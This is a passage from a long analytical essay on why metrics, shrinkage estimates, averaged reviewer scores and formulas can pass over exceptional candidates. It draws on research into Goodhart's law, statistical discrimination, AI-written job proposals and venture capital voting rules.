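| Howard | .356 | .281 | .292 | .291 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .277 | .282 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .233 | .238 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .208 | .226 | .200 |
| Total error | 350% | 100% | 90% | 95% | |

Both repairs improve the estimates for Clemente and Alvis, whose early averages were on the correct side of the group mean. They worsen the estimate for Munson, which already had the largest error, because his early average was on the wrong side. Any method that gives more weight to extreme scores does so even when those scores are the result of luck.

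Pericchi and Perez reduced total error by 5% with the Cauchy version in the table and by 7% with two more elaborate versions. Of those two, the one with the lower error estimated Clemente at .291, almost the same as ordinary shrinkage did, and the other estimated him at .309. Lower total error therefore does not guarantee a fairer estimate for the exceptional player, even among methods designed to achieve both.

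The evidence for heavy tails is also weak, since it comes from 18 players whose later results were already known. Pericchi and Perez report that two standard methods for choosing between models slightly favoured the bell-curve versions when applied to the early-season data. An analyst using those methods in April 1970 would have had no reason to choose the version that later did better. The data include too few extreme cases to show much about how heavy the tail is.

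Collecting more data on each person is a more dependable remedy. If Clemente had hit .400 over 450 at-bats instead of 45, the noise variance would have been a tenth as large, and the same formula would have given an estimate of about .363. Shrinkage therefore lowers the estimates of exceptional people most when their records are short.

### When some people's scores are noisier

Shrinkage doesn't change a ranking if all the scores are equally noisy, because every score moves the same proportion of the way to the mean. A funder that picks the 100 highest scorers would therefore pick the same people. Shrinkage would affect applicants only if the funder used a fixed cut-off or based the size of each grant on the estimate.

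Shrinkage can change a ranking when some measurements are noisier than others. Efron and Morris also applied it to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the rate expected from its residents' ages, but its figure was very noisy. Shrinkage reduced the 29% to 3.5%, and the city fell from first place to twelfth. The second city's figure was much more precise and fell only from 21% to 19%.

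Employers face the same problem if a test measures some groups of workers less accurately than others. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, analyse a model that Edmund Phelps published in 1972, in which an employer knows a worker's test score and group. The best estimate of the worker's skill is a weighted average of the score and the group mean. The weight on the score is the test's reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in skill. This is the baseball formula in another form. When employers use group membership this way to judge individuals, economists call it statistical discrimination.

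Suppose two groups have the same distribution of true skill, a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The test's noise has a standard deviation of 5 for group A and 10 for group B. The employer accepts anyone whose estimated skill is at least 120.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the individual's score | 80% | 50% |
| Estimated skill of someone who scores 130 | 124 | 115 |
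| Score needed for acceptance | 125 | 140 |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Chance of acceptance with a true skill of 130 | 84% | 16% |

An exceptional applicant from group B is far more likely to be wrongly rejected than an equally skilled applicant from group A, even though the employer has no prejudice and estimates both groups' averages correctly.

The effect reverses at the bottom of the scale. A score of 70 gives an estimate of 76 in group A and 85 in group B. Aigner and Cain note that if employers pay all workers their estimated skill, group B's gains at the bottom offset its losses at the top, and both groups earn the same on average. There is then no group discrimination as they define it, which is average pay out of line with average productivity. But the gains offset the losses only if employers also hire low scorers. An employer with a high cut-off hires none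 of them, so group B's losses at the top are not offset.

Using a cut-off score of 125 for both groups would not remove the problem. The exceptional applicant from group B would have a 69% chance of passing instead of 16%. But a group B applicant who scored exactly 125 would have an expected skill of only 112.5, so the employer would also accept more false positives.

How much real discrimination works this way is uncertain. Phelps mostly assumed that the test was more reliable for Black workers than for white workers. Aigner and Cain doubt this, citing evidence that the SAT predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. They also conclude that statistical theories probably explain little of labour market discrimination. In *Statistical Discrimination and the Distribution of Wages* (2024), Bharadwaj, Deb and Renou used American wage data to test a general model of statistical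 discrimination. Their results suggest that employers' prejudice against Black workers also plays a part.

In the example, better measurement would remove the disadvantage. If applicants from group B took four independent tests of the same quality and the employer averaged the results, the noise would fall from 10 to 5. The employer could then give both groups' scores the same weight, and an applicant with a true skill of 130 would have an 84% chance in either group.

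## Why the top scorers are often not the best, and what gaming adds

Shrinkage allows for luck when an institution estimates a high scorer's ability, but it doesn't change the ranking if all scores are equally noisy, so luck still affects who gets the places. A simple model shows how many of the best candidates miss out because of luck, even when nobody manipulates a score.

### Merit plus luck

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a score as the sum of two parts:

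score = goal + error

A candidate's score is the sum of their true value, which the institution wants to select for, and error, which is everything else that affects the score. Suppose the two are independent, both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the institution accepts the top 1% by score. The people it accepts have an average true value of 1.9. The 1% of candidates with the highest true value average 2.7, but only 27% of them are accepted.

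The others lose their places to people with less merit and more luck, because there are many more such people. The cut-off score is about 3.3, so someone with a true value of 3 needs only a small positive error to pass and has a 39% chance of doing so. Someone with a true value of 1.5 has a chance of just under 4%. But about 29 times as many people have a true value near 1.5 as near 3, so the people near 1.5 take almost three times as many places.

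This is a mild failure. An average true value of 1.9 still exceeds the true value of 97% of applicants, and no other way of using the scores would give a higher average. The chance of acceptance also rises with merit, from 17% for someone at the edge of the true top 1% to 76% for someone with a true value of 4.

### When large errors are common

The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail. The table shows the average true value of the people accepted, in standard deviations. In the last column, the errors have the same standard deviation as before but follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). In this distribution, very large errors become only about eight times rarer each time their size doubles.

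| Share accepted | The truly best | Top scorers, bell-curve error | Top scorers, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Heavy-tailed errors do no extra harm when the institution accepts 10% of applicants, because most of the errors are small. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of those accepted peaks at about 1.4, when the institution accepts the top 3%. Stricter cut-offs than that select worse applicants on average, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from great merit.

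Errors this large can't occur in exam marks, because the marks have a maximum, but they can occur in citation counts, for example when a scientist buys hundreds of citations.

Metrics do better in the same calculation if true value has the heavy tail and the errors follow a bell curve. The top 0.1% then score at least 6.2, with an average error of only 0.5, so nearly all of their score comes from merit. The value of research is plausibly heavy-tailed, so an extreme score may be good evidence of an exceptional project, provided that the errors are not heavy-tailed too.

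### Benign, weak, strong and catastrophic forms

In the model, an institution makes the score a target, in the sense of Goodhart's law, by accepting only cases above a high cut-off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two forms of the law. Raising the cut-off further is useless under the weak form and harmful under the strong form.

For an example of the weak form, suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. Once the cut-off passes 1, the average true value of the people accepted stays at about 0.9, and raising the cut-off further increases only their average error.

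The strong form, in which a higher score goes with a lower true value among top scorers, can occur when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from this case. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, accepting fewer than about half of the candidates may be counterproductive, and with a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%. The warning is too strict for the heavy-tailed column above, where the correlation is 0.71. Their formula rules out any selection at that correlation, but the institution does best by accepting only 3%.

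*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, which occurs when both parts of the score follow bell curves. Among people above a very high cut-off, differences in score are almost no guide to differences in merit, but the group's average merit still rises with the cut-off. A funder in this position can trust the cut-off but should ignore the ranking above it.

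The 2025 definitions of the other forms also differ from the 2024 ones. Under the 2025 definitions, the law is weak if the average true value stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The heavy-tailed column therefore shows the strong form by the 2024 definition, because a stricter cut-off does harm, but the weak form by the 2025 definition, because the average falls only towards the average for all applicants.

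Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that extreme selection can do no better than accepting people at random. This happens when the error is independent of true value and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of true value. They call this outcome catastrophic, which overstates it. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of those accepted instead rises without limit as the cut-off rises. They mainly study training AI systems on learned scores, where the errors they found looked light-tailed. They concede that error and true value are probably not independent in practice.

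Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. When both parts follow bell curves and the cut-off m is high, the average true value of the people accepted is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations). With equal variances, the average is half the cut-off. It always rises with the cut-off if the goal varies more than the error.

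The expected value of the goal can fall as the score rises if the error varies more than the goal and the two are negatively correlated. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their correlation is −0.75. Their covariance is then −1.5, and the expected value of the goal falls by 0.25 for each extra point of score. The highest scorers are therefore worse than the average applicant, even though neither the goal nor the error has a heavy tail.

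Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a heavy-tailed case in which the people with the least merit tend to have the largest errors. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of those selected falls toward its minimum. Under one version of their assumptions, doubling a high cut-off cuts that average to a quarter. With a somewhat lighter tail, it cuts the average to an eighth, so a lighter tail is not always safer. Such a link between low merit and large errors is plausible wherever people who cannot win on merit have the most reason to inflate their scores.

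### Failures that need no gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures by cause into four variants.

Regressional failure, the kind in the simple model, happens because selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Height and basketball skill are correlated, for example, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few people. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable with any inexact metric.

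Extremal failure happens when the relationship between score and goal changes at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than those it was built for, so a formula based on moderate readings would underestimate the damage from a severe storm. For an institution, the risk is greatest with candidates unlike any in its records.

In causal failure, the institution's action breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. A planner who chooses a site for its strong winds and then fills it with windmills may slow the wind enough to make the original measurements useless.

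Adversarial failure requires other people with goals of their own, such as scientists who buy citations. It is the only variant that needs gaming, though gaming can make the other three worse. If an institution merely picks from a fixed set of cases, and nobody reacts to the metric, only the regressional and extremal variants can occur. Eliminating cheating would therefore not make the top scorers the best candidates.

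### From Goodhart's law to proxy failure

The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell, who Manheim thinks probably discovered the idea first, made a related argument about social indicators. He warned that the more decisions depend on an indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor.

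The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 paper on the assessment of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." As *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* explains, researchers whose livelihoods depend on countable output change their behaviour and their idea of quality. Managers also start to judge research by numbers instead of its content.

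*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) groups these ideas under the name "proxy failure". It begins with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials tried to prevent plague by paying for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear in the streets, and some people bred rats for the reward.

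John and colleagues argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises when people gain or lose something according to the proxy and there are ways to raise it that do not serve the goal. The second condition is easy to meet in a complex system, and raising only the proxy often takes less effort than serving the goal. Their theory doesn't require deliberate cheating. An institution that keeps rewarding high scores will eventually favour methods that produce them, even if nobody designed the methods for that purpose.

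The manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. A large bank rewarded branch managers for customer satisfaction and soon was rewarding some of its least profitable branches. Economic models of such cases usually imply that an employer should offer weaker rewards when workers can distort the measure, which may help explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

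Pressure does not always lead to failure. A firm whose internal targets drift too far from profit will lose money, and may go bankrupt if it doesn't change them. Public institutions often lack this correction; a funder, for example, doesn't lose customers when it chooses the wrong projects.

One commentary published alongside the paper notes that rules of thumb also depend on proxies but do not fail through this kind of feedback, perhaps because everyone involved wants the same thing. Another argues that proxy failure in academia has gone further than the paper describes, and that outsiders now exploit the measures that researchers pursue. John and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that failure is more likely in more complex systems. Their theory identifies where to look for gaming but doesn't predict how much there will be.

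### How imitators hurt honest outliers

Gaming harms people who don't take part in it, because it raises the cut-off. In the earlier model with bell-curve errors, suppose 10,000 people apply for 100 places, and 500 of them, who are no better or worse than the others on average, find a way to add 2 points to their scores.

The cut-off rises from 3.3 to 3.7, and the 500 take about 58 of the 100 places. The average true value of the people accepted falls from 1.9 to 1.6. An honest applicant with a true value of 3 now has a 24% chance of a place instead of 39%.

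If everyone except this applicant adds 2 points, the metric ranks the others as well as it did before. John and colleagues call this inflation, as with school grades, and note that an inflated proxy can still be informative. But the cut-off is now 5.3, and the honest applicant has about a 1% chance of reaching it. An exceptional person then has to game the metric just to keep a fair chance, even if doing so takes time or compromises their integrity.

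Gaming also makes a high score weaker evidence of merit, so a sensible evaluator will give it less weight. That hurts an exceptional person with no connections or reputation, who may have no other way to stand out.

### AI-written job applications

A written application used to provide this kind of evidence, because a good one took effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied what happened when AI removed most of that effort. It used data on coding jobs from Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. A language model graded how well each proposal fitted the job, on a scale from 0 to 18.

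Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually got a higher grade for it, and those whose proposals had higher grades were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have recognised this, since a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of about 26 dollars.

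In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. In data from March 2024 onwards, proposals written with the tool had an average grade of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Grades no longer predicted which hired workers would do the job well, and the value of a better proposal fell to about 15 dollars. Grades varied more than before, but the differences no longer reflected the workers' effort.

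To find out who gains and who loses, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information but everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT. The table shows how much each group's chance of getting a job changes. A worker's cost is the lowest pay they could accept for the job, and the low-cost and high-cost columns cover the bottom and top fifths of workers by cost.

| | All workers | Low-cost workers | High-cost workers |
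|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by ability | −19% | −15% | −24% |
| Bottom fifth by ability | +14% | +14% | +39% |

Able workers lose because employers can no longer recognise them and rely more on price. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they cannot easily compete by charging less. Reputation and other visible characteristics are a poor substitute for a good proposal, since they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers gain slightly in the simulation, by less than 1%, because the savings from lower wages outweigh the loss from hiring less able workers, so they have little reason to fix the problem.

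The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024, because real proposals had lost about 42% of their value to employers, not all of it. Galdin and Silbert also measure ability only indirectly, inferring it from workers' prices and the time they spent on applications. And because the top fifth is a much larger group than the exceptional few, the results show that able people as a group lose when a signal becomes easy to produce, but not whether the most exceptional lose more than the rest.

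Other research is less pessimistic. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on excellent letters written by people. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) concludes that applicants' access to AI can lead evaluators to make either more mistakes or fewer.

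Employers can also look for evidence that is harder to imitate. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. A short trial would help an unusual worker whose work is better than their application, but only if an employer is willing to offer them one.

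### Proposals written for evaluators

Research funders face a similar problem, according to Heimo Müller of the Medical University of Graz, who has spent almost four decades as an applicant, coordinator and evaluator. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), he argues that funding increasingly rewards the ability to present research in a form that evaluators can assess. Applicants learn which proposals succeed and imitate them. They promise definite results, stress feasibility and play down uncertainty. A proposal that admits nobody knows the answer tends to score lower.

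Müller thinks three trends are making this worse. Consultants now write proposals for a fee, and some advertise a success rate of 65% in a European funding scheme for innovative companies, about three times the average. AI makes it easy to produce polished text. And funders are short of expert reviewers, partly because the people who know a specialised field best often have ties to the applicants. Reviewers who know the field less well have to rely more on presentation, the part of a proposal that consultants and AI can most easily improve.

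The account is one insider's observation and doesn't measure how many good projects lose out. The consultants' success rate is also weak evidence, since it comes from their own advertising and they may choose clients who would have done well anyway. But the mechanism is the same as in the model. If many ordinary projects gain the features of an excellent proposal, the cut-off rises, and an original project without those features is less likely to be funded.

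Müller doubts that more detailed criteria would help, because they give applicants more to imitate. Manheim suggests making imitation harder by keeping the metric secret, choosing it at random, or choosing it only after people have done the work. These methods protect honest outliers, but they also make decisions harder to predict and challenge, which can seem unfair and reduce trust in the institution.

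## Why averaging reviewers' scores passes over divisive proposals

Careful reviewers often disagree about a proposal, and an institution has to combine their scores into one decision. The rule it uses affects which outliers it accepts, even when nobody games the scores.

Suppose five reviewers mark two proposals out of 10. All five give the first proposal a 7 (good). One gives the second a 10 (outstanding), and the other four give it a 5 (mediocre). The table compares four rules. Under the majority and unanimity rules, a mark of 7 or more counts as a yes vote. Under the champions rule, a proposal needs only one strongly convinced reviewer, which here means one mark of at least 9.

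| Rule | Marks of 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | Marks of 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 6.5 | Accept (7.0) | Reject (6.0) |
| Majority | Accept (5 votes) | Reject (1 vote) |
| Unanimity | Accept (5 votes) | Reject (1 vote) |
| Champions rule | Reject (no champion) | Accept (1 champion) |

Whether rejecting the second proposal is a mistake depends on why the reviewers disagree. If all five are judging the same thing, the lone 10 is probably an error. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, supports majority voting in such cases. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. If one yes vote were enough, as in a polyarchy, the committee would accept 83% of bad proposals.

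Reviewers may be judging different things. The one who gave a 10 might be the only engineer and know that the technology is a breakthrough, while the others see an average team and an average market. A ceiling effect can then hide how much the breakthrough is worth. Suppose a quality marked 5 adds 1 unit of value, one marked 7 adds 2, and one marked 10 adds 50. The first proposal, with five 7s, is worth 10 units, and the second, with one 10 and four 5s, is worth 54, although the first has the higher mean mark. If the reviewers had estimated value directly, the mean would have favoured the divisive proposal.

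### When each reviewer sees a different quality

*Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) models this second kind of disagreement. A project's value is the sum of several independent qualities, and the committee wants to invest if the value exceeds the cost. Each member learns exactly how good one quality is, knows only the distribution of the others, and votes yes or no. The committee invests if at least k of its N members vote yes, so k is 1 under the champions rule and N under unanimity.

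A member's vote changes the outcome only when exactly k − 1 of the others vote yes. A sensible member therefore assumes that this is the case, and votes yes if their own quality is above the threshold t that solves

t + (k − 1) × H + (N − k) × L = cost

where H is the average quality seen by members who vote yes and L is the average seen by those who vote no. The threshold falls as k rises. A member who needs others to agree can count on them having seen something good too, while a lone champion has to assume that everyone else was unimpressed.

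The best rule depends on how exceptional projects arise. Suppose a project has two independent qualities that follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its total is 6. Two qualities of 3 are then about 8,100 times as likely as a 6 and a 0. If the qualities instead follow a power law with a minimum of 1, where the probability of exceeding x is x to the power −1.7, and the total is 100, a 99 and a 1 are about 6,100 times as likely as two 50s. Statisticians call this the catastrophe principle, because one huge claim can account for most of an insurer's losses in a terrible year. When qualities have heavy tails, as in the power law, an exceptional project usually has one extreme strength and is ordinary in other ways, so most committee members will see nothing special in it.

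The next table shows the model's results for five members who each judge one of a project's five qualities. In both cases, the cost is set so that about 1% of projects are worth funding. Net value is the average gain per project considered, as a percentage of the gain under the best of the three rules.

| Rule | Bell curve: projects funded | Bell curve: net value | Power law: projects funded | Power law: net value |
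|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions | 1 in 2 million | practically 0 | 1 in 100 | 100% |
| Majority | 1 in 450 | 78% | 1 in 3,000 | 0.7% |
| Unanimity | 1 in 440 | 100% | 1 in 320,000 | practically 0 |

Under the bell curve, a lone champion would need to see a quality 5.2 standard deviations above average to justify the cost, which almost never happens. Good projects are good in several ways, and a unanimous committee finds some of them because each member needs to see a quality only about half a standard deviation above average. Under the power law, a champion needs to see one quality about 16 times the average, while a majority needs three qualities each about three times the average, which rarely occur together.

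The champions rule would have a smaller advantage in real committees, because Malenko and colleagues concede that assuming independent qualities exaggerates it. They also point out that members who share a goal and can talk would tell each other what they had seen instead of voting. In the five-member example, adding up the members' exact estimates would always give the right decision. The model therefore gives a reason to avoid yes-or-no votes and coarse marks when value is heavy-tailed, but not to avoid averaging altogether.

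Conversely, if a project's qualities can be disastrously bad but not extremely good, a terrible project usually has one terrible flaw, which perhaps only one member can see. Requiring unanimity then works best because it gives that member a veto. This rule suits weak-link problems such as food safety.

### How venture capital firms vote

Malenko and colleagues asked managing partners at 55 of the largest American venture capital firms how their investment committees vote, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% of the firms used a champions rule, which lets a single partner make the investment whatever the others think. Another 30% let a single partner invest unless a colleague used a veto. At the next stage, only 20% used a champions rule, and even fewer did for more mature companies. Most of these firms invest at every stage, so the same firms were changing their rule.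 This suggests that the reason lies in the investments rather than the firms' cultures.

These figures come from a July 2020 draft. In *Catching outliers*, the version the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report the same change of rule between stages. They add that the firms say they use the champions rule to "catch outliers".

The 2020 draft also examined the returns on 8,603 rounds of investment in American start-ups. At least three quarters of seed rounds returned nothing, but the top 1% returned at least about 125 times the investment. For the third round and later, the threshold for the top 1% was about 20 times. These figures leave out more than half of the rounds in the data because their returns were unknown. They also describe how investments turned out, while the model depends on what partners could see beforehand.

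The returns explain only part of the firms' behaviour. In the first round after seed, the top 5% returned at least 20 times the investment, compared with about 9 times for seed rounds, and the top 1% returned at least 78 times. Returns at that stage are still very uneven, yet most firms have already given up the champions rule. Partners may also be less willing to let one colleague commit the money because later investments are usually larger.

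Malenko and colleagues used a numerical example to estimate how much the voting rule matters. It had five partners and 20 relevant qualities, and together the partners could see at most a quarter of them. The qualities followed the same kind of power law as above. Every project had a 50% chance of failing completely, whatever its qualities, and the champions rule accepted 1% of projects.

| | Champions | Majority | Unanimity |
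|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one investment returns at least ten times its cost | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.65% |
| Chance of at least one such return in 25 investments | 55.7% | 20.2% | 15% |
| Return exceeded by the best 5% of investments | 5.0 times | 3.2 times | 3.0 times |

These results follow from the example's assumptions, not from observations of real funds. The 3.2% is at least plausible, since slightly under 5% of the seed rounds in the data returned ten times the investment. But the example assumes a heavy tail, and the champions rule would lose its advantage if the tail were light enough. The survey shows that successful firms use the rule, but not that the rule made them successful.

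### Pet projects

A champions rule gives every member the power to spend the institution's money on a favourite. Malenko and colleagues model this by letting members give extra weight to the quality they personally judge. Members may do this because they distrust their colleagues' judgement, or because they want their opinion to seem important and help their career. If the extra weight is large enough, champions push through so many poor projects that a rule requiring more votes does better. Malenko and colleagues suggest this may be why large companies rarely seem to use the champions rule for their own research projects.

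Champions can also be biased without knowing it. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied the internal records of a large American start-up accelerator, which gives young companies money and training in exchange for shares. Judges first scored each company independently, using the same documents. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or university scored the company 8% to 11% higher than other judges did. The difference disappeared in later rounds, when the judges interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring. An institution that wants champions may therefore do better to let them speak to their colleagues before they decide.

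### Do the scores predict anything?

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that when partners score deals, the totals don't correlate strongly with returns. He said this approach selects "the mush in the middle, with no big flaws but no great strengths".

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, offer evidence that scores and the judgements behind them do carry information. They examined more than 8,000 deals that one early-stage firm considered. The companies that the firm scored and invested in did better than those it scored and turned down, which did better than those it never scored. The firm's help to its own companies could partly explain the first difference but not the second, because it invested in neither of the latter two groups. Howell (2016), in *Learning and Success in Entrepreneurship*, similarly found that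 judges' rankings in nearly 100 competitions for new ventures predicted later financing and employment, whether or not a venture won.

Part of the conflict may come from which deals people compare. A firm knows the returns only on deals it made, and if it chose them by score, all of them scored well. Suppose scores and success both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants. Among the top 10% by score, the correlation is only about 0.23. A partner reviewing the firm's investments could therefore conclude that the scores were nearly useless, even though the firm had used them effectively to reject weak applicants.

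Andreessen's complaint is more plausible for the very best companies. In Jang and Kaplan's study, only 13% of the companies the firm invested in went on to raise more than $25 million. The firm had judged each company's team, market, product and prospects for a sale or stock market listing. Team quality predicted whether a company would get its first funding, but market and product were better predictors of large financings and long-term success. Chicago Booth's *Should the ‘Jockey’ Come Before the ‘Horse’?* adds that the firm may have missed some companies with the greatest potential. An overall judgement that gives too much weight to the team would miss such companies even if every reviewer agreed.

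### Averages against champions on the same companies

Fitzgerald and Ray's records allow a more direct test of the champions rule. The accelerator chose companies by their average score after the second interview. Fitzgerald and Ray worked out which companies it would have chosen by the highest score from any one judge. They then compared the 48 companies that only the average selected with the 63 that only the highest score selected.

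The companies selected by the average score were 11 percentage points less likely to have gone out of business than those selected by the highest score, but their later valuations were about a third lower. Malenko and colleagues would expect a champions rule to produce this pattern of more failures and bigger successes, but the evidence for the difference in valuations is weak because it comes from only 79 companies with a known valuation. The accelerator had also invested in the companies selected by the average and rejected the others. Its money and training may explain some of the better survival among the companies it backed, though they make the higher valuations of the rejected companies more surprising.

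Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, asked whether disagreement among judges helps to distinguish between companies with the same average score. The study covers 2,650 start-ups in 67 competitions, where at least three judges separately scored each company from 1 to 7. Among companies with equal averages, those that judges disagreed about more later raised more money, earned more revenue and were more likely to be sold successfully or listed on a stock market. They were no more likely to fail. Disagreement predicted success only for companies with unusual ideas.

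Gius explains this by competition. Rivals can easily copy an idea that everyone likes at once, but when many people dismiss an idea, its founders have time to build a lead. For example, the investor Fred Wilson turned down Airbnb because he couldn't imagine air mattresses in living rooms competing with hotels, although junior members of his team were enthusiastic. Disagreement still predicted success after Gius allowed for companies that were very strong in some respects and weak in others, so Malenko and colleagues' explanation can't account for the whole effect. However, Gius could match only 1,060 of the companies to the main database of outcomes, and about half the sample came from a single competition in Arizona.

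The two studies' findings on whether divisive companies fail more often seem to conflict because the studies compare different things. Choosing by the highest score means accepting some companies with lower averages, and Fitzgerald and Ray found more failures among them. Gius held the average constant and found no extra failures among divisive companies. An institution that worries about pet projects could therefore keep using average scores but favour the more divisive of two proposals when their averages are close. That would help a proposal with marks of 10, 6, 6, 6 and 6 (an average of 6.8) against one with five marks of 7. It would do much less for the proposal with one 10 and four 5s, which would still need a champion.

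## Whether people judge unusual cases better than formulas

A champion who backs a proposal with a low average mark is overruling a formula. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl called a prediction clinical if a person weighs the evidence and statistical if a fixed rule combines it. Most comparisons since then have favoured the rule or found no difference, which is the best argument for keeping metrics despite their mistakes on outliers.

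### The case for formulas

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, even though one might expect an interview to help them notice something unusual.

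In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout state this pattern as a "Golden Rule", which holds that, given the same evidence, a formula predicts social outcomes at least as reliably as experts, and usually more reliably. They also mention a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters.

The formula can be very simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared ways of predicting how professors at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students a few years after admission. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the professors' later ratings. A formula using exam scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college, with weights fitted to past data, reached .38. Weighting the three measures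 equally raised the correlation to .48.

Equal weighting means converting each measure to standard deviations from the average and adding the results. Suppose applicants average 650 on the exam with a standard deviation of 75, and their grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. An applicant with a 750 on the exam and a 3.3 grade average scores 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53, and one with a 680 and a 3.7 scores 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20. Few people could make this trade-off consistently in their heads for hundreds of applicants.

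Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors recorded several features of tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated each sample's overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did.

The Oregon comparison is less decisive than it looks because only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings. With so few students, the committee's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.2 to .6. The committee had also used its ratings to choose these students, which tends to lower the correlation, as with venture capital scores. But the case for formulas doesn't depend on Oregon, since Dawes could find no study in which people beat a formula when both used the same coded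 information.

### The broken leg

These comparisons measure accuracy over many cases, most of them ordinary. Meehl himself described a situation in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it may not include any.

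Meehl also warned that people who are allowed to make exceptions find too many. The broken leg in his example is easy to verify, and it would obviously keep someone from going to the cinema. An interviewer who senses hidden drive in a weak applicant can't easily verify it or tell how much it would affect the applicant's work.

Whether overriding a formula helps depends on how common exceptions are, how often people recognise them, and how often people see one that isn't there. Suppose a formula decides 1,000 cases, and gets ten exceptions wrong and 80% of the other 990 cases right. A reviewer who recognises eight of the exceptions corrects eight mistakes. If the reviewer also mistakes 5% of the ordinary cases for exceptions, they reverse about 50 more decisions. About 40 of those decisions were right and become wrong, and about 10 were wrong and are corrected by luck. Overall, the reviewer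 adds about 22 mistakes.

In general, overrides reduce the number of mistakes only if

p × r > (1 − p) × f × (2a − 1)

where p is the share of cases that are exceptions, r is the share of exceptions that the reviewer recognises, f is the share of ordinary cases in which the reviewer wrongly claims an exception, and a is the formula's accuracy on ordinary cases. In the example, f has to be below about 1.3%.

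The table also shows harm. As in the earlier comparison of rules and discretion, an ordinary mistake counts as 1 unit of harm and a mistake about an exceptional case counts as 50.

| Exceptions recognised | Ordinary cases wrongly claimed | Reversals per 1,000 cases | Change in number of mistakes | Change in harm |
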